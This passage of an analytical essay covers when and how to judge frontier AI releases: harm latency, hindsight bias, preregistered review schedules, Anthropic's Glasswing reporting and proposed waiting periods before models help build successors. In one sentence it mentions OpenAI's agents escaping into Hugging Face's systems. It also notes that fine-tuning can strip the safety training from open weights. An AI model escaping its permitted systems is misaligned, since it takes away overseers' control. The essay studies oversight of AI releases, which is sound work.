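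The calculation is too favorable to the developer, because a period without incidents under hosted access is evidence about a model with its safeguards on. Once the weights are published, safety training is the only one of the developer's safeguards that still applies, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. They recommend that developers simulate such attacks before release and judge the model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. They also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI similarly encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult.

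The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped to write, presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. The order of the stages was sensible, but two weeks was too short for defenders to fix much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) suggests tying defenders' early access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protection for the open-source software that others rely on. Milestones are a better test than a date because defenders may be no safer after two weeks or two months if they haven't fixed anything.

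Koh and Sanguanmoo give a more general argument for moving in steps. In their mathematical model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. A regulator caps how much the firm may scale up per period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this adjustable cap gives the regulator the best worst-case result when it doesn't know what the firm has privately learned. Going slowly preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives, but delays the gains if the technology turns out to be good.

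The model has only one firm, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival will release the same capability while the first firm waits. It also fits hosted access much better than open weights. A regulator can let a firm expand hosted access from 50 partners to 500 and then to the public, but publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. Any useful speed limit on open-weight models therefore has to apply before the weights are published.

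### If nobody knows the latency

The 80% rule depends on delays that people rarely know before a release. If the slow class had a mean latency of 12 months instead of 24, the 80% date would be month 27. If the mean were 48 months, it would be month 84. A critic could fairly object that this range is too wide for the rule to give much guidance.

A rough estimate of the latency is still enough to choose between a verdict at four months and one at four years, though not between month 40 and month 50. At month 4, about 8% of the total slow harm would be visible with the shortest of these latencies and 2% with the longest, so it is too early to judge slow harms with any of them. At month 45, the shares would be 95% and 55%, which is a good basis for a verdict in the first case and a fair basis for a provisional one in the second.

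Delay estimates should also improve with practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessments after deployment that compare real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. If a developer writes down the delays it expects, it can check them against what happens after each release and adjust them for the next. It has to allow for incidents that haven't happened yet, and for delays that shrink as criminals gain experience.

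Until there is a good record, evaluators can use a range of dates. If the plausible dates run from month 27 to month 84, the verdict should stay provisional until month 84 unless enough harm appears sooner to settle it. That is a long wait, but people may still act in the meantime.

### Catastrophes that no window is likely to catch

Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. It would still have a 95% chance of getting through its first five years without one, so five years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that a release carries no such risk. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk above 1% a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of observation without a catastrophe. That could mean watching 60 similar releases for five years each, and by then the earliest models would be a poor guide to the latest.

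Such a risk can still outweigh everything in the record. If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary incident, a 1% annual chance of it is as bad on average as ten ordinary incidents a year. The 80% rule doesn't help, because most of the danger can pass without leaving any evidence of how large it was.

Rare catastrophes need a separate judgement, based mainly on what the developer knew or could have found out before release. An evaluator can ask how dangerous the model was with its safeguards removed, whether outsiders checked the tests, and how large a risk the developer accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": AI changes faster than researchers can collect evidence about its effects, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed.

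Later near misses and smaller incidents can still inform the evaluation. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes that a single severe incident should trigger a response that many minor ones would not. Under that approach, the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems would deserve its own review even in a year with few other incidents. If such an event reveals a danger that the tests missed, the developer should also revise its verdict on the earlier release.

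This lets critics condemn a release that never hurt anyone, and developers may object to that. But the critics have to point to a bad test or a reckless decision. A developer can answer them by showing that it tested well, but five years without an incident is not a sufficient answer on its own.

### Why equal windows can still mislead

If a release's harms and benefits arrive at different speeds, counting both over the same period gives more weight to whichever comes first.

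Suppose a release will eventually bring benefits worth 100 and harms worth 150, and the benefits appear with the fast class's delays and the harms with the slow class's. After 12 months, benefits worth 95 and harms worth about 35 should be visible, so the release would look like a clear success. If the harms were fast and the benefits slow, an evaluator could make the opposite mistake and condemn a model for cyberattacks in its first year, long before any medicine developed with it had reached a patient.

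Publicity can widen the gap, because companies have good reason to announce benefits immediately, as Anthropic did with Stripe's coding project, while criminals conceal what they do. But some benefits are even harder to see than crimes, because if a defender uses a model to fix a flaw and no attack follows, there is no incident to report.

The comparison is fairer once about the same share of the benefits and the harms should be visible. A judge who has to decide earlier can scale up both to estimate their eventual totals. In the example, dividing the benefits by 95% and the harms by 24% gives estimates of 100 and about 150, which correctly shows the release doing more harm than good. The judge should give a wide range for the harms, because that estimate is based on a small share of the eventual total and is much less certain. At month 4, with only 4% of the harms visible, scaling up would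 multiply every reported harm by about 24, so a single mistaken report could reverse the verdict.

The comparison should include estimates of benefits that are ten years away, rather than count them as zero, and of harms expected over the same ten years. It should include only benefits and harms attributable to the release. If Mythos 5 helps scientists find a medicine they would have found six months later with a rival's model, the benefit of the release is that patients get the medicine six months sooner.

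## Committing to evaluation windows in advance

Someone who chooses the evaluation window after seeing what happened can often choose one that gives the verdict they want. In the earlier hypothetical example, a release leads to ten incidents on average. A developer that has promised to report at month 12 has a 9% chance of knowing of no incidents by then. That chance rises to 43% if the developer can report at month 6 instead and never return to the subject. A critic can make the same release look worse by waiting for a bad week and publishing then.

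The timing of a retrospective can bias its verdict even when everyone involved is honest. People tend to write retrospectives when something reminds them of a release, and an attack in the news is a much stronger reminder than a quiet month. A developer can avoid much of this bias by publishing a review schedule before the release, with the dates, questions, data and thresholds that judges will use.

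### What people do once they know the outcome

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won, and they estimated that the chance of a British victory had been 57%. A group that heard the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that ending at 38%, compared with 21% among people who didn't know.

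This is hindsight bias. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated that ending as too likely. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment with almost 900 people and found the same effect.

Outcome bias affects how good people think a decision was, not how likely they think its result was. Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, and told them that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, although his death gave them no new information about the risk. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect than in the original study, even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

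The two biases need different remedies. Writing down a 5% risk before release helps with hindsight bias, because later judges can check their memories against the record. But the students had the 8% figure in front of them and still blamed the physician for the death. The safest way to keep the outcome from influencing a judgement of the decision is to make that judgement before anyone knows the outcome, so a good review schedule starts before the release.

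### Six looks at the same release

Even when the dates are fixed in advance, each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose someone checks every six months for three years whether incidents have risen above their normal level, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the six checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The chance of a false alarm is lower when the checks share data. If each check counts everything since the release, the sixth uses mostly the same data as the fifth, and six equally spaced checks give a false-alarm chance of roughly 15%. In either case, a critic who reports only the worst of the six results will fault many harmless releases.

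The usual way to limit false alarms across several checks is to make each check stricter. If six independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of about 0.85%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. However, stricter checks also make it easier to miss a real but moderate rise in incidents. For an open-weight model, it may be sensible to accept an overall false-alarm rate above 5% if a false alarm leads only to an extra investigation.

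Choosing among several measures on one date causes the same problem. For example, the IWF's counts of still images and videos diverged in 2025. A schedule therefore has to name the measure as well as the date.

### How medicine fixes its dates

Medical researchers commit themselves through preregistration. Before collecting data, they file a dated public plan that states the main outcome, when they will measure it and how they will analyse it. They can still run other analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which results came from the planned ones.

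Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute before and after 2000, when researchers had to start registering their main outcome. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 later ones did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed too, such as the quality of the standard treatments that new ones had to beat. But freedom to choose the outcome very likely contributed to the earlier successes.

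A plan helps little unless someone checks the results against it. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. Only nine reported their outcomes properly, and the rest left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

Drug regulators also set dates for reviewing a medicine after its approval. In the US, the FDA can require a risk programme, such as special training for doctors, for a drug with serious side effects. By law, the company has to assess the programme within 18 months, within three years and in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more assessments, or drop the later ones after three years if the risks are under control.

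In the EU, a company normally reports on a new drug's safety every six months until two years after it reaches the market, then yearly for two years, then every three years. Regulators can change the timetable for particular drugs. The reports become less frequent because a regulator usually learns most about a drug when many patients start taking it.

The American dates would suit slow misuse of a model fairly well. Under the delays assumed for slow harms, 39% of eventual incidents should be visible at 18 months, 70% at three years and 96% at seven. The European pattern is better for fast harms, because a gap of 18 months would be far too long for them.

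Timetables don't guarantee useful reports, though. When the US health department's inspector general examined the American programmes in 2013, nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for.

### Did Anthropic keep its 90-day promise?

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it promised to report publicly within 90 days (by 6 July) on what it had learned and on the fixes and improvements it could disclose.

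The update of 22 May, which reported 75 patched flaws, came on day 45. It covered each of the promised subjects at least partly, so on a literal reading Anthropic kept its promise with six weeks to spare. But Anthropic called it an initial update and put off much of the detail until patches were widely in use, without giving a date. In June, *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by the critic flyingpenguin, still advised readers to defer any decision that rested on the claims about Mythos until the report due on 6 July.

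Anthropic had also published a public ledger of individual flaws and what had happened to them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger was then not updated again until about the beginning of September. Someone who looked at it on 6 July, as the critic suggested, would have found nothing newer than the entries from May.

The promise had a starting point and a deadline, but no threshold and no agreed way of counting. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. If Anthropic had promised 300 by then, it would have met the target only by the dashboard's count. Claude and the software's maintainers also rated severity differently. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for a company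 that sells information about software flaws, but the discrepancies are in Anthropic's own figures.

More usefully, Anthropic could have promised to publish, by 6 July, the share of flaws reported to maintainers by 7 May that had been patched, using the maintainers' severity ratings. Every flaw counted would have had at least 60 days for a repair. Anthropic could have published this figure without revealing any unpatched flaw.

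### The waiting period and its clock

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a minimum waiting period before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait is part of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better AI models), one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer.

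Anthropic will try a shorter version itself, waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for such research, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

Critics immediately worked out how little delay this would add. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got 37 days for the same policy, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They got 126 days for a 60-day wait. Lifland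 estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and recommends a longer period. The last two estimates aren't independent, because both come from models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

The right length also depends on what someone can learn in that time. The passage containing the proposal gives a date but doesn't specify a question the developer must answer or a result that would extend the wait. Amodei's other principles include testing and embedded evaluators (outsiders with roughly the same access as employees), which could supply both the question and the result. Without them, a developer could comply by waiting 90 days without learning anything about the model.

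The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the waiting period but would start it later. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. A week earlier, in *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton had similarly proposed that labs use only publicly released models for internal research.

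The difference can be large. Suppose that Anthropic had finished training its first Mythos-class model on 15 February 2026, and that Fable 5 counts as the public release of that class.

| Rule | Earliest use in building a successor |
|---|---|
| 14 days after training | 1 March |
| 90 days after training | 16 May |
| 90 days after public release on 9 June | 7 September |

Under either rule that counts from training, the developer could have used the model to work on its successor before the public had tried the model. Patel mainly argues that building a successor is more dangerous than public use. If a developer doesn't trust its safeguards and monitoring enough to let the public use a model, it shouldn't trust them while the model builds a more powerful one. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because serving the public takes effort that a developer could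 put into research.

Moving the start of the clock would change what developers do. Under Patel's rule, every month a developer keeps a model secret slows its research, which wouldn't happen if the clock started at the end of training. But the pressure to release early could also lead a developer to cut its safety tests short, although Patel says that labs should take the time to build proper safeguards.

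AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, likes the amendment but doubts that 90 days of public use would show that a model is safe to build its successor. This doubt seems right, because Patel would allow the public version to refuse frontier AI research, and if it did, the public wouldn't be testing the use that matters most. Even for ordinary misuse, 90 days is short, because only about a third of incidents would be visible by then under the delays assumed for the fast class of harm.

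### Dated duties in policies and laws

Some developers and governments already require reviews on fixed dates. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. This version commits Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

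Several more deadlines appear in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and in California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026.

| Source | What the developer has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Publish a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months |
| EU code | Update its report on its most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
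| EU code | Assess its own safety framework | At least every 12 months |
| EU code | Report a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Review its safety framework | At least once a year |
| SB 53 | Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

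These duties keep information about current models up to date, and the incident deadlines should shorten reporting delays. But none of them requires the developer to report how a named release turned out after three or five years. The EU code's six-monthly updates apply only while a model is among the developer's most capable, and a developer can skip one if a stronger model is due in less than a month. For a model with open weights, the duty could lapse long before most of the slow harm is visible.

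Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mostly sets out arguments about future harm, for instance that serious unknown misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. A retrospective could later use those arguments as a record of what Anthropic believed in 2026, but somebody would have to commit to writing the retrospective.

Anthropic's way of recording changes is worth copying because it lets readers check results against what the company had promised. Anthropic (2026) publishes earlier versions of its policy with redlines, copies that mark what changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does the same for goals. One goal, set on 19 February with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to match what all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme had achieved in finding ways around its safeguards. The page keeps the original wording and the planned test,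 and lists the goal as completed on 6 October and removed from the current list on 19 October.

### A review schedule for an imaginary release

Suppose North, the luckier of the two imaginary developers from earlier, plans to publish the weights of a new model on 1 March 2027. It forecasts that criminals will eventually use the model in three attacks on recently disclosed software flaws and build four lasting services on it, such as fraud tools. In January it files the following schedule with a public registry that it doesn't control.

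| Item | What North commits to |
|---|---|
| Clock start | The first public download of the weights, even if it comes from a leak |
| Judges | Three outsiders whom the registry appoints, with a search budget that North pays in advance |
| Counting | An attack or service counts if two investigators link it to the model or a modified copy |
| Attribution | The judges report gross harm first, then estimate attributable harm from the date of the next comparable open-weight model |
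| Missing data | The judges record "not known", which never counts as a pass |
| Extra reviews | A death or a hospital shutdown linked to the model triggers a review within 30 days and leaves the other dates unchanged |
| Amendments | The registry keeps the old wording and adds the date, the reason and the number of incidents known that day; the judges report results under both versions |

| Date | Question | Data | Threshold | What changes if the result crosses it |
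|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Is publishing reasonable on what North knows? | Forecasts; outside tests with safeguards removed | Two judges say no | North doesn't publish |
| 1 April 2027 | Do the safeguards hold? | 500 fixed harmful requests, put to public modified versions | Any version answers more than half | North treats its next open-weight model as having no safeguards |
| 1 November 2027 | Do attackers break into systems faster? | Incident reports; two security firms' investigations | 6 attacks | Defenders get the next model 90 days before its weights come out |
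| 1 March 2029 | Are criminals building services on it? (provisional) | Searches of forums and marketplaces | 6 services | North offers new models through hosted access only until the next review |
| 1 March 2029 | Did open weights bring benefits that hosted access wouldn't? | Published research and adapted models | Fewer than 20 examples | North must justify open weights afresh for its next model |
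| 1 December 2030 | How much slow harm was there? | The same searches, repeated | 7 services | North stops publishing weights until the judges approve a new policy |

If a result stays on the right side of its threshold, the verdict is "in line with the forecast", not "safe".

The dates for misuse come mostly from the 80% rule. About 83% of attacks in the fast class should be visible by November 2027. If North's forecast of three attacks is right, the judges should expect to know of about 2.5 by then, with about a 4% chance of six or more. If the true total is ten, they have roughly a five in six chance of finding at least six. A threshold of three would catch more bad releases but would also raise a false alarm nearly half the time when North's forecast was right.

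The same calculation gives a false-alarm chance of about 2% for services in 2029 and 4% in 2030. The chance of at least one false alarm across the three counts of misuse is at most about 10%. North could lower this by raising the thresholds, but it would then be slower to notice that its forecast was wrong.

All of these figures depend on invented delays. A real developer would have to publish its own assumptions with the schedule, so that anyone judging the release in 2030 could tell whether its forecast was wrong about the harm or about the timing.

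### Would such a schedule work?

An evaluation schedule that runs until 2030 may be out of date within a year. Anthropic brought three new versions of its responsible scaling policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Old requirements can also do damage. The person who led the work on version 3 wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that some earlier requirements had been distorting the company's safety efforts.

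That is a good reason to allow amendments, but not to leave the dates open. If a new kind of misuse appears, the judges can add a question and label it as a late addition. They could also cancel the 2030 review if hardly anyone still uses the model, as the FDA can cancel its later assessments. The record of amendments matters most when a developer relaxes a threshold just before a review. The developer may have a good reason, but readers should know that five attacks had already happened when it raised the limit from six to ten. The record therefore needs reliable dates, and Garrity found that the reveal dates in Anthropic's ledger didn't show when the entries had appeared.

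Developers can also game a schedule by forecasting a lot of harm, since a forecast of 20 attacks makes almost any result look acceptable. But North would have to defend that forecast to the judges before publishing, and newspapers would presumably take an interest. Underfunded searches are harder to prevent. A developer that passes when the judges find little has a reason to pay for little searching, so North's search budget is fixed before the release.

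Missing data is the most serious difficulty for open weights, because nobody has a list of who uses the copies. Searchers can partly check how much they miss by working in two separate teams. If one team finds eight criminal services and the other finds six, with four in common, they know of ten between them. The standard estimate of the total, which ecologists also use to count animals, is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, so the teams have probably missed about two. The estimate is too low when some services are so well hidden that neither team could find them, which is likely with careful criminals.

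A "not known" verdict at least prevents a failed search from being treated as good news. But it puts a heavy burden on developers, who might be unable to get a passing verdict even if their model was harmless. That burden seems fair for a model that can build attacks on browsers, but excessive for a small translation model, whose developer could reasonably use a shorter schedule or none.

One weakness of developers judging themselves is that they can also set the standard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. The company has since given outsiders a somewhat larger role. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has since April been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve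 the reviewers. The August report also includes Claude's review of the main risk assessment, but this is no substitute for an outside review because the assessment is about Claude models.

The choice of headline figures shows why independence matters. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly self-assessment, company president Daniela Amodei says defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. The number may be right, but it counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed, a choice critics had already objected to in June. An outside judge with a schedule set in April would have had to report whichever number the schedule specified.

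Outside judges have interests too. A rival may want a release to look reckless, and a reviewer who hopes for more work may go easy on the company that pays. North's schedule partly addresses this by letting the registry choose the judges, but that would require a registry willing to do so and developers willing to accept its choices. Until then, a developer could still publish its dates and thresholds and apply them itself, and anyone could compare the number of known attacks with the developer's published limit.
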